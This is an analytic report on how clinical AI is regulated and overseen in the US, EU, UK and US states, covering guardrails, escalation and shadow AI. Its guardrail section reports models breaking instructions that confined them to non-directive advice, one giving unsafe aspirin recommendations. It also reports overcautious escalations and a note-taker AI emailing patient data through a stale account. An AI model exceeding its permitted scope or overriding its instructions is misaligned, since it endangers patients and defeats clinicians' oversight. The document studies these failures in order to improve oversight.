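The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. Software that drafts a report from a radiologist's written findings can be exempt from device rules, unlike software that reads the scan itself. Language models mostly work on text, so many of their clinical uses easily meet these two criteria, and whether they count as devices depends on the other two.

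The sepsis alarm in the example uses information in the patient's record. If it analysed hourly heart-rate readings, it would fail the first criterion as well. In practice the FDA doesn't review every such tool, because hospitals often build their own.

Software that advises patients instead of professionals can't qualify, however good its explanations are.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

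Under the FDA's 2022 version of the guidance, which software companies disliked, software had to offer a list of options to meet the third criterion. A developer whose tool found only one suitable antibiotic had to add others or have the tool regulated as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria.

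Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes single-recommendation software as potentially exempt. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the statute and has only promised not to enforce it. Covington's reading fits the text better. Such a tool is still legally a device, and the agency could withdraw its promise without Congress. The FDA also hasn't explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate, which is an often contested clinical judgment.

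The old rule helped oversight in one way, because a doctor who sees three possible antibiotics has to choose between them rather than just agree to one. But doctors given lists padded with unsuitable drugs would have learned to pick the first item, so the FDA probably gave up little by dropping the requirement.

The agency also relaxed its position on risk scores. It won't take action against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless the software predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

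That distinction reflects the FDA's continuing concern with time-critical decisions. In 2022, the agency excluded them under the third criterion. Critics objected that this criterion doesn't mention urgency, so the FDA now excludes them mainly under the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The practical result is the same. Covington notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical".

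The FDA also moved automation bias to the fourth criterion, where it treats urgency as a factor that worsens the bias. Cooley complains that the agency's only citation is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That is thin support, but the larger weakness is that the FDA connects automation bias mostly to emergencies. A doctor signing forty routine drafts at the end of a clinic isn't in an emergency, but she is still short of time, and nothing about the task prompts her to slow down.

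### Being able to review and actually reviewing

The fourth criterion depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do. A maker meets it by giving them enough information to review the advice, whether or not they use that information.

Two of the FDA's examples show this: the chemotherapy list from the table and a tool that ranks treatments for depression. Both search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The chemotherapy tool is exempt because it also supplies the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings on each drug's label. The depression tool is regulated as a device because it doesn't provide this information. Its maker could apparently avoid regulation by adding the information to the screen, even if no psychiatrist ever opened it.

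In both examples, the FDA writes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. This is an assumption about hospitals that developers don't have to prove. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", and it wouldn't normally see the results because exempt products don't go through FDA review.

The rule can reasonably be defended because a manufacturer controls what appears on the screen but not how long a doctor looks at it. If the exemption depended on doctors' behaviour, the same software could be exempt in a quiet clinic and regulated as a device in a crowded one, and no company could know in advance which rules applied. Congress also had good reasons not to put every drug-interaction checker through device review.

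But this defence depends on somebody else checking what the doctors do, and device law doesn't assign that job to the hospital. A modest improvement would be to require companies to run usability tests with seeded errors before they claim the exemption. These tests would identify tools whose mistakes clinicians miss even under good conditions, though they wouldn't show what happens in every clinic.

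Clinicians may also have less information for reviewing AI advice, even though the exemption relies on their ability to review it. Federal rules for certified health-record software require "model cards", which describe how a decision-support algorithm works. The government has proposed removing that requirement but hadn't finalised the change by July, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

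Language models make the fourth criterion harder to apply, and the January guidance doesn't directly address AI. A doctor can check a model's recommendation against a guideline it cites without knowing how the model works, but she can't easily tell which parts of a long record the model didn't use.

### How a cleared product may change

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before making a significant change to a device. That rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker expects to retrain every few months. The FDA therefore lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what the risks are. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission if they pass the tests.

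Suppose the maker of an AI that reads adult X-rays plans to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan might require at least 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on a fixed set of images. The company can release the new version if it meets both thresholds, but not if sensitivity falls to 86%. The company can't use a plan to adapt the product for children, because the product has to stay within its intended use.

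The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, years before Congress authorised them (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The plans are a sensible way to keep a product within tested limits, but they do little for the clinicians who review its output. A radiologist who has learned where the old version goes wrong has to learn again after an update, and better average performance can hide a new kind of mistake.

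Devices built on language models pose a further difficulty because another company may change the underlying model without asking the device's maker. The FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. Makers could repeat the original tests after every change. Innolitics wants them to run the tests nightly to catch changes a supplier hasn't told them about.

The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly supports this. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) is more doubtful that it will happen, because the agency has offered similar trades before and been reluctant to make them. The monitoring also couldn't rely on error reports from the clinicians who use the tool, because if they miss most of its mistakes, the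 reports will make it look safe. The FDA has suggested having independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, which would avoid this problem.

#### Sorting tools by autonomy and harm

The discussion paper grades a tool by how independently it acts and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. The first scale runs from giving information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Liu and Liu's levels resemble this scale but leave out potential harm. Under the paper's grading, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even when the AI acts alone in both cases.

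Innolitics notes that a chatbot that tells someone how to change their insulin dose is directing an action, even if it adds "talk to your doctor". It also notes that the FDA would count excessive escalation as a failure, since sending everyone to the emergency department causes harm too.

None of this is policy yet. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and Covington thinks formal guidance could take months or years. The paper doesn't settle which generative AI tools count as devices.

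### The European Union

European device law also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, but it lacks the American exemption for reviewable advice. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions normally falls into Class IIa or higher. An independent inspection organisation, called a notified body, must assess such software before sale. The chemotherapy list that is exempt from FDA review would probably need this assessment in Germany.

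The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a second set of duties. A medical AI is "high-risk" under the Act if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

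Article 14 is better than the FDA's fourth criterion because it covers the power to intervene as well as the information behind the advice, and it isn't limited to deciding who is exempt. But it is still mainly a rule about design. A maker could put a warning about automation bias on the login page and argue that this helped the reviewer stay aware of the bias, though the warning might not raise her catch rate.

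Article 26 partly fills that gap by placing duties on the organisation that uses the AI. A hospital will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It will also have to follow the maker's instructions for use, so a European hospital that runs children's X-rays through a tool meant for adults could break the law, even though an American one wouldn't. The article doesn't mention time, so a hospital could give a well-trained radiologist full authority over the AI but only 20 seconds for each scan. She would then have to argue that "support" includes enough time to look.

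These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, according to a table from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. The duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for high-risk systems that the Act lists by use instead of by product law, such as AI for emergency patient triage. Listed systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

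The amendments also weakened an existing duty. Organisations using AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they now have to take measures to support staff in developing that understanding. A hospital could comply by offering a course that few of its doctors attend.

Article 14 may never apply to medical devices automatically. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving them to Section B of the Act's first annex. The high-risk duties would then apply only if the Commission adopted a further act to impose them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The July amendments made this move for machinery but not for medical devices, and the proposal for devices is still pending. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee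 approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes a committee text that largely keeps the Commission's plan. The full Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

The industry argues that a separate AI assessment would repeat work that device law already requires. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer, whose maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor safety. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) replies that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give it meaning.

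MedTech Europe is probably right about clinical validation. Its argument about oversight is weaker, because device law has general rules on usability and training but nothing as specific as Article 14. The July amendments already let the Commission lift particular AI Act duties where product law gives equivalent protection. Using this power would remove the duplicate testing and leave Article 14 in place, which looks better than moving the whole category.

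### The United Kingdom

The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates clinical software there under device regulations dating from 2002. Makers of Class I products certify their own compliance, and no outside body checks the product first. Annie, the tool that produced a false diabetes diagnosis, could therefore reach general practices as a Class I device.

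The MHRA has proposed moving much more software into higher risk classes. Since June 2025 it has enforced stricter duties on makers to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. Its AI Airlock testing programme, running since 2024, lets companies and the regulator work through difficult products together. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare.

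Its most relevant statement on oversight is one of the principles it published with the FDA and Health Canada in 2021, which asks developers to focus on how the human and the AI perform together. This is arguably the right standard because it concerns what the clinician and the software achieve, rather than what the software makes possible. But it is guidance, and a company can sell a Class I tool without showing anyone how well clinicians perform with it.

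### State laws that require a human

American states have gone further than Congress in requiring human review, but the laws are narrower than summaries often suggest. For example, Georgia's House Bill 887 died in committee, according to LegiScan's *GA HB887* (2024), but an article on JD Supra reported that the state had enacted the bill, which required "meaningful review" of AI outputs in clinical care. Georgia did pass a law in 2026, but it concerns insurers.

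| State | Main rule | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California | A qualified clinician must decide whether insured care is medically necessary | January 2025 |
| Illinois | AI may not make therapy decisions or conduct therapy; a licensed professional must approve treatment plans | August 2025 |
| Texas | Practitioners must review records that AI creates and disclose their use of AI in diagnosis | September 2025 |
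| Texas | Insurers' AI may not decide, even partly, that care is unnecessary | September 2025 |
| Georgia | Insurers may not issue AI denials without a review involving a clinical peer | January 2027 |

Most of these rules restrict insurers. Seven states passed such laws in 2026, and more than a dozen now have one, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Restricting insurers is politically easier, and a denial of coverage is easier to regulate than a consultation because it has a date, a written reason and often an appeal.

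How much clinician oversight these limits require depends on their wording. Texas forbids an insurer's AI from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* lets AI take part in the decision as long as a clinical peer "participates" in the review and the AI doesn't supersede that person's judgment. Under that wording, a physician who approves hundreds of proposed denials a day could claim to have participated in all of them.

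The strictest laws on AI in clinical care cover mental health. Colorado and Maine followed Illinois in 2026 with laws that let licensed professionals use AI for administrative or supplementary support but forbid it from making independent therapeutic decisions or communicating therapeutically with clients. These laws limit which tasks AI can do, so they work even if the professional is a poor reviewer. But they would also forbid an AI therapist that turned out to be safe and effective.

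California requires a clinic to disclose that AI wrote a clinical message to a patient unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The exception is sensible if the review is real, but it could reward nominal oversight. A clinic that wants to avoid the disclaimer has a reason to record a review, and the patient cannot tell whether the professional read the message or only clicked to approve it.

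Texas has a better model in its rule for behaviour analysts, who often work with autistic people. According to Manatt Health, they must personally check AI-assisted treatment materials and record in the client's file that they did so. If the AI suggests a restrictive or punishing procedure, they must consider gentler alternatives and write down their reasons. An analyst could still invent the record, but an inspector could at least compare it with the case.

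Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required many organisations to carry out risk assessments, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a lighter version that largely exempts healthcare providers and FDA-regulated devices. The federal government may override other state laws. The White House has pressed states to stop regulating AI, and a draft bill in Congress would impose a three-year block on state laws about developing AI models. The draft doesn't cover state laws on the use of AI, so most clinical review requirements would remain in force.

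### Who can authorise a prescribing AI

Utah's agreement with Doctronic raises the opposite problem, since the state loosened its own rules but federal law may still forbid what it allowed. In a 2026 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, summarised in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Paper*, Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen argue that a state can waive its own law, but that doing so doesn't make an unproven medical technology lawful at the federal level.

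They first argue that the AI may be a medical device. If it is, Doctronic would normally need FDA authorisation before using it on patients, even in a pilot, and it doesn't appear to have sought any. FDA guidance supports their argument. As long as a physician approves each renewal, Doctronic could say that its AI advises a professional. In the next phase, the AI will issue renewals itself, so it will no longer be advising a professional at the moment of decision and will have trouble meeting the third and fourth criteria.

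Their second point concerns the word "prescriber". Federal law requires that a prescriber authorise any refill, and describes that person as a practitioner "licensed by law". Gerke reads this to mean a licensed human. She notes that a bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify under certain conditions, which suggests that it doesn't qualify now. An unpassed bill is weak evidence of what an older statute means, but Doctronic wouldn't currently qualify even under this one, which requires both a state's permission and FDA authorisation. Doctronic has only the state's permission.

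Utah has a case too. States, not the FDA, license doctors and regulate medical practice, so "licensed by law" arguably means whatever state law permits. Every Doctronic prescription also carries a clinician's name, and a renewal continues a decision a human prescriber already made, much as a pharmacist's emergency refill does.

The first of these replies is the strongest, but Utah has suspended some of its rules for one company, not licensed the AI as a practitioner. The clinician's name helps little if she never saw the case. The comparison with a pharmacist is also awkward for the state, because pharmacists are licensed professionals and Utah's own AI office has said that Doctronic is exercising clinical judgment.

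Gerke, Parikh and Cohen therefore seem to have the better legal argument about the autonomous phases, though it is weaker while the pilot remains in its first phase. In practice the outcome depends on the FDA, because private citizens can't sue to enforce the federal drug and device statute. The agency has signalled that it won't intervene, but it could reverse that position, and a hospital that had relied on it would then have a prescribing system without federal authorisation.

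FDA review wouldn't necessarily stop AI from managing medication. The agency has already cleared a product from UpDoc that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses. According to Innolitics, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the dose. The patient's clinician sets the range of allowed doses. This design addresses much of the objection about the prescriber, because a licensed human has decided in advance what the patient may receive.

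## Keeping the system within its task

Written limits don't prevent an AI from exceeding its task, so a hospital also needs technical controls. The most reliable are hard stops, which ordinary software enforces outside the model. For example, if the software that sends prescriptions rejects every drug that isn't on an approved list, and opioids aren't on the list, the AI can't renew an opioid however the patient words the request. Other controls, such as an instruction to refer complicated cases to a doctor, depend on the model behaving as intended. The table lists the controls in the order they usually apply to a case.

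| Control | Is it a hard stop? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Patient check | Yes, for facts in a verified record | The record is wrong |
| Input check | Yes for missing data, no for false data | A patient leaves out a symptom |
| List of permitted actions | Yes | The list includes something too risky |
| Rules on outputs | Yes for a drug or dose, rarely for free text | Advice appears in an unexpected form |
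| Escalation | Only for fixed triggers | The model doesn't recognise a complication |
| Logging | No, it only records | Nobody reads the log |
| Version control | Yes, if the hospital can fix the version | The supplier changes the model |

### Checking the patient and the inputs

Software can easily confirm a patient's age or identity, but other facts in the record may be wrong. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a Google research chatbot that interviews patients, at a Boston clinic. They excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Two of the 114 patients who started the chat turned out partway through to be ineligible, because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit listed in their chart. A tool that talks to patients therefore has to keep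 checking eligibility during the conversation, which depends on understanding what patients type.

An input check can reject a blurred photograph or require a recent kidney test, but it can't make up for data the tool has no access to. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) describes a model that checks each prescription in isolation, without the patient's earlier medicines, allergies or kidney function. It can compare a dose with the package insert but can't detect that a patient's kidney function is too poor for the usual dose. A hospital should connect the missing data or confine the tool to checks that don't need it.

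### Permitted actions and blocked outputs

An AI agent that logs in with a doctor's account can potentially do anything the doctor can. It is safer to give the agent its own account, with rights that cover only its task and expire on a set date. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. Without any hacking, an AI note-taker joined an online meeting through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked there.

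The next control checks what the AI is about to send. *Artificial intelligence-based internet hospital pharmacy services in China* describes software that compares each prescription with rules drawn from drug labels, guidelines and the law. The software warns of overdoses, drug interactions and duplicate medicines. If the patient has a condition that makes the drug unsafe for them (a contraindication), it stops the prescription from being sent. Pharmacists also review prescriptions, and staff check them again when dispensing.

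Blocking works best for actions that are never right within the task. The only hard stop here is the block on contraindications. An overdose triggers just a warning because doctors sometimes have good reasons to exceed the dose on the label, and blocking every such prescription would push them to find ways around the system.

These rules are simple because a drug and a dose are stored in separate fields that software can read. Free text is much harder to control, since no list could contain every sentence that amounts to a diagnosis. Developers can instruct the model not to diagnose, or use a second model to screen its replies.

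### Instructions alone

Instructions were a weak control in a test by Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), reported in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They gave the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 a prompt based on the FDA's criteria for exempt decision support. The prompt told the model to support a professional's judgment without directing it, and gave specific diagnoses or treatment orders as examples of breaking the rules, especially in emergencies.

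The researchers used scenarios from five specialties and ran each one five times. They asked first for preventive advice and then for help with an emergency, such as a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from an intern who didn't know what to do. Their 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, gives the share of replies that broke the instructions:

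| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency with the intern's plea | 80% | 36% |

The zero for Llama-3 slightly understates how often it gave forbidden advice. In four of its preventive-care replies, such advice appeared on the screen before a refusal quickly replaced it, so a clinician could have read it. The models broke the rules less often with the plea, which was meant to have the opposite effect. Each percentage is based on only 25 replies, so the decrease may be due to chance.

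The preprint describes all the suggestions as clinically appropriate, but in its own list of examples Llama-3 recommends aspirin for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat an overdose and can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, so either the list or the description is probably wrong. GPT-4 gave better advice, suggesting naloxone for the overdose. Naloxone is the right drug, and few hospitals would want a tool to withhold it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that instructions fail to confine a model than that the resulting advice is dangerous.

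Both models are now very old, and nobody seems to have published the same test on current ones. Newer models may well follow such instructions more reliably. A hospital can easily check this itself, because the test takes only 75 replies per model. The hospital should use its own prompt and repeat the test after every update.

### A second model as a guardrail

Google's researchers also considered instructions insufficient, partly because worried patients ask for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a version of AMIE that takes a patient's history but may not give individual medical advice, defined as a diagnosis for that patient or a recommendation of tests, treatment, referral or other steps tailored to them. A second model screens each reply before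 the patient sees it and rewrites any advice it finds, up to three times. This is stronger than an instruction, but advice can still reach the patient if the second model fails to recognise it.

After the chat, AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message giving the patient a diagnosis and plan. A physician reads both alongside the transcript and edits them. She then either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

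The researchers tested this with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times by text chat, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three groups were under the same ban on giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

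| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Conversations with definite advice | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by an AI | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message to patient approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

AMIE broke the restriction in six of its 60 conversations, and nurse practitioners or physician assistants broke it in five of theirs, which is effectively the same rate. AMIE's breaches were fairly mild. In one borderline case, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. When an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE declined to discuss specific possibilities.

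A single evaluator judged each conversation, though, and advice is hard to define. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AI conversations, they agreed on only 80% of them. The comparison is also unfair to the physicians, who normally give advice as they take a history and had no training in withholding it.

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing AMIE's cases than physicians in an earlier study spent on full consultations by text. But the reviewing physicians' edits made AMIE's diagnoses less appropriate in 21.7% of scenarios, and independent raters approved of the physician's final decision in only half of them.

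A strict ban on advice can also delay urgent help. Under the study's definition, telling someone with crushing chest pain to go to hospital could count as forbidden advice, and a physician who reads the note hours later can't give it in time. A working system needs a written exception for emergencies, preferably with fixed wording that appears as soon as a patient reports certain symptoms.

### AMIE with real patients

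The Boston study tested AMIE with real patients but did not bar it from telling them about possible diagnoses, which it framed as points to discuss with their clinician. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults completed a chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live, ready to stop it for a risk of harm, serious distress or a request to end it.

The supervisors never had to stop a chat. They intervened with comments three times, once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, though its first suggestion was right in only 56%. Independent physicians rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found its plans less practical and less cost-effective.

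None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Clinic staff had also screened out emergencies beforehand. The study can't show how often the 2025 bar would hold with real patients, because Brodeur and colleagues gave AMIE a looser task under much tighter supervision.

The later check by the patient's own clinician was less dependable than the live one. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, clinicians reported having no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. A process that relied on that reading would have failed in about a quarter of the surveyed cases, even with no fault in the AI.

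Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a larger trial with the healthcare provider Included Health to compare Google's AI with standard practice. Google has since launched the trial but hasn't yet reported results.

### What escalation costs

Fixed triggers, such as a dose that doesn't match the pharmacy record, can force an escalation. For everything else, the developer must choose how cautious the model should be. Based on Utah's first results from Doctronic, the AI would recommend roughly 720 of every 1,000 requests for renewal and escalate the other 280. Physicians would consider 31% of the escalations overcautious, so about 87 reviews would be wasted and 193 would be useful.

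Each escalation led to a telehealth appointment, according to the state's data sheet as quoted by Human Progress. If an appointment takes 15 minutes, the 87 unnecessary ones use almost 22 hours of clinicians' time, and the patients have to wait. This gives Doctronic an understandable reason to loosen the threshold.

The difficulty is that the model can't cleanly separate the 87 from the 193. If it could, it wouldn't have escalated the 87. Suppose a looser threshold removes 60 of the unnecessary escalations but also 20 of the useful ones (both numbers are invented):

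| Out of 1,000 requests | Current threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 280 | 200 |
| Unnecessary escalations | 87 | 27 |
| Useful escalations | 193 | 173 |
| Recommended for renewal | 720 | 800 |
| Renewals on which a physician would want more information | 65 | 85 |

The company saves 80 appointments, and the number of questionable renewals rises by almost a third. Yet physicians' agreement with the renewals falls only from 91% to 89%, because the total number of renewals has grown too. Once the AI renews prescriptions by itself and physicians check 5% of them, their sample would contain about four questionable renewals instead of three, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance.

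Not all 85 would harm someone, since a lab result that a physician wants to see often turns out to be normal. But the risk varies greatly by drug, so a developer should loosen the threshold one drug group at a time, starting with drugs for which a mistaken renewal does little harm. Before each change, physicians should review a batch of the cases that the new threshold would no longer escalate. These are the cases most likely to go wrong, and a random sample of all renewals would mostly miss them.

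### Logs and versions

*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a 2026 editorial, calls for traceability wherever AI influences medication. In practice, this means recording the input, the output, the model version and what the clinician did with the result. The log should also include outputs that the controls blocked. If a rule blocks 200 forbidden prescriptions a month, similar advice may be getting through in the model's free text.

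Changing the model can make earlier test results unreliable. After 50 encounters in the Boston study, AMIE was running slowly, so the researchers switched it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, but the main results combine both versions. That is tolerable in a small, closely supervised study. For routine care, European and British rules call for structured and validated updates, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A hospital that can't keep the same version should at least require its supplier to announce changes, and should rerun its own tests after each change.

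### Chatbots the hospital never approved

None of these controls apply if a doctor types a patient's details into ChatGPT on her phone. The hospital can block the website on its own computers, but it can't control her personal device. It has no log of what she asked, and if she copies the answer into the record, a later reader sees only her name.

Estimates of how often health workers use unauthorised AI tools vary widely. In a December 2025 survey of 518 American health professionals and administrators, 17% of all respondents and 15% of doctors had used one at work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. One in ten respondents had used one for direct patient care. These figures are probably too low, because some respondents may not have admitted to breaking rules.

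British figures are higher, but they measure clinicians' use of AI tools through personal access. This isn't always forbidden, and many employers may have no rule about it. The Royal College of Physicians' (RCP) *The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI* reports that 69% of 305 UK physicians use personal access to tools such as ChatGPT for clinical questions. That figure looks high beside the RCP's *Snapshot of UK physicians*, a June 2025 survey in which 30% never used AI in clinical practice and another 33% rarely did. Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* reports that, among more than 2,100 British GPs, 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves and 4% combined these with tools from their practice. Together, these 15% make up more than half of the GPs who use AI.

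Doctors have practical reasons for using unauthorised chatbots. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson and Holmén (2026) analysed written answers from a survey of 357 Swedish physicians. Some wanted a second opinion on a rare case, while others wanted to reduce paperwork or make up for gaps in their hospital's systems. The answers date from the winter of 2023–24, when hospitals offered fewer alternatives, but half the respondents in the American survey still cited a need for faster workflows.

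Petersson and Holmén conclude that a ban alone isn't enough, which seems right. If doctors have no useful alternative, a ban mostly leads them to stop mentioning what they use. An approved chatbot as quick as the public one would bring many of their questions back under the hospital's controls. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which ran the American survey, sells such tools and so benefits from this conclusion. Its survey also found that 30% of administrators but only 9% of care providers help write AI policy, which may explain why approved tools don't always suit the people who need them.

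Hospitals also bypass their own procedures. In a survey by the security company Imprivata, nearly three-quarters of healthcare organisations reported deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least sometimes (Gliadkovskaya, 2026, *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*). Imprivata has an interest in that finding too, but a hospital that deploys unapproved agents itself will struggle to enforce a rule against doctors using chatbots.

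### Scope creep

An approved tool can also gradually come to be used for other tasks, the scope creep that Michelle Mello warns about. The first approval involves tests, a contract and often a committee. An extension looks like a small addition to a tool people already trust, so it's easy to approve with little scrutiny, even though the tool's good record comes from a different task.

Mello sees Utah's pilot as a possible "camel's nose in the tent", a small opening that lets in something much larger. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* quotes her as wanting someone "firmly holding the reins when the camel emerges". Utah announced the renewal pilot in January 2026 and by October had approved Nolla's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

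This expansion isn't scope creep in Mello's sense, because Nolla has its own agreement and its own stages of physician review. Google also widened AMIE's task between its two studies, but it added live supervision and started with a ten-patient safety pilot. The danger is an extension that nobody tests. Its signs include:

- The tool handles drugs, patients or documents that the original tests didn't cover.
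- Staff use an output for a new purpose, such as treating a drafted summary as a diagnosis.
- A supplier's update switches on new functions by default.
- Exceptions to the list of excluded patients become routine.
- The escalation rate falls, although nobody approved a new threshold.
- The tool does more each year, but physicians review the same number of cases.
- Nobody can say who approved the latest extension.

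Someone who checks the log against the written task limits every few months will find most of these extensions. Adding one more statin to a list that already has five is a minor change that needs only a short review, not a full new trial. Adding a blood thinner, a new age group or the power to change a dose creates a different task, and a physician should again approve every case.

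## Choosing which cases a clinician reviews

Having a physician approve every case is the most thorough and most expensive form of review. A hospital can instead have clinicians check the AI's work after it takes effect, check only a sample, or serve as one of two readers alongside the AI. It can also let the AI handle some cases alone.

| Arrangement | Harm it can stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Any error the clinician notices | Clinician time on every case, and a wait for the patient |
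| Review after action | Harm that builds slowly or that someone can still reverse | The same clinician time, without the wait |
| Review of a sample | Repeats of a fault that turns up in the sample | Little time, but most errors go unseen |
| AI as one of two readers | Errors that the human reader notices | One human reading per case, plus time to settle disagreements |
| No case review | None in the individual case | No clinician time, but someone has to audit the system separately |

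Suppose an AI renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and a careful review takes three minutes (both numbers are invented). Reviewing all of them takes a physician 100 hours a month, whether she does it before or after the renewals go out. Reviewing a 5% sample takes five hours. If she finds on Tuesday that the AI wrongly renewed a statin on Monday, she can phone the patient before much harm is done, but a patient who has become allergic to the drug may already have been harmed by Monday's tablet.

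*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a clinic in Singapore that has used AI since January 2025 to decide which patients have to wait for a radiologist. The clinic takes 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month. If the AI rates an X-ray as normal, the primary care doctor may look at it and act straight away, and a radiologist reports on it by the next day. X-rays it rates as abnormal go to a radiologist the same day. A day's delay hardly matters for a slow-growing tumour but could for a collapsed lung, so the doctor must still be able to recognise a sick patient whatever the AI shows.

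### The diabetic eye device

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices anything. American guidelines therefore recommend a yearly eye examination, but many patients don't get one. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* reports that 50–60% of people with diabetes on Medicare do, compared with 30–40% in smaller health systems and poorer urban populations.

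In 2018 the FDA authorised an autonomous device meant for these patients, then called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore. Trained staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the retina, and the software gives a result on the spot without a specialist looking at the image. The *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes, 198 of whom had more than mild disease. The AI detected 87.2% of those 198, missing about 25, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It could grade the images of 96.1% of participants.

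The trial's best feature was its standard of comparison. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin judged each patient from wider photographs and retinal scans that the AI never had, which made the trial a stronger test than checking the software against a local doctor. But 198 patients is a small number. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so its lower end is below the researchers' 85% target.

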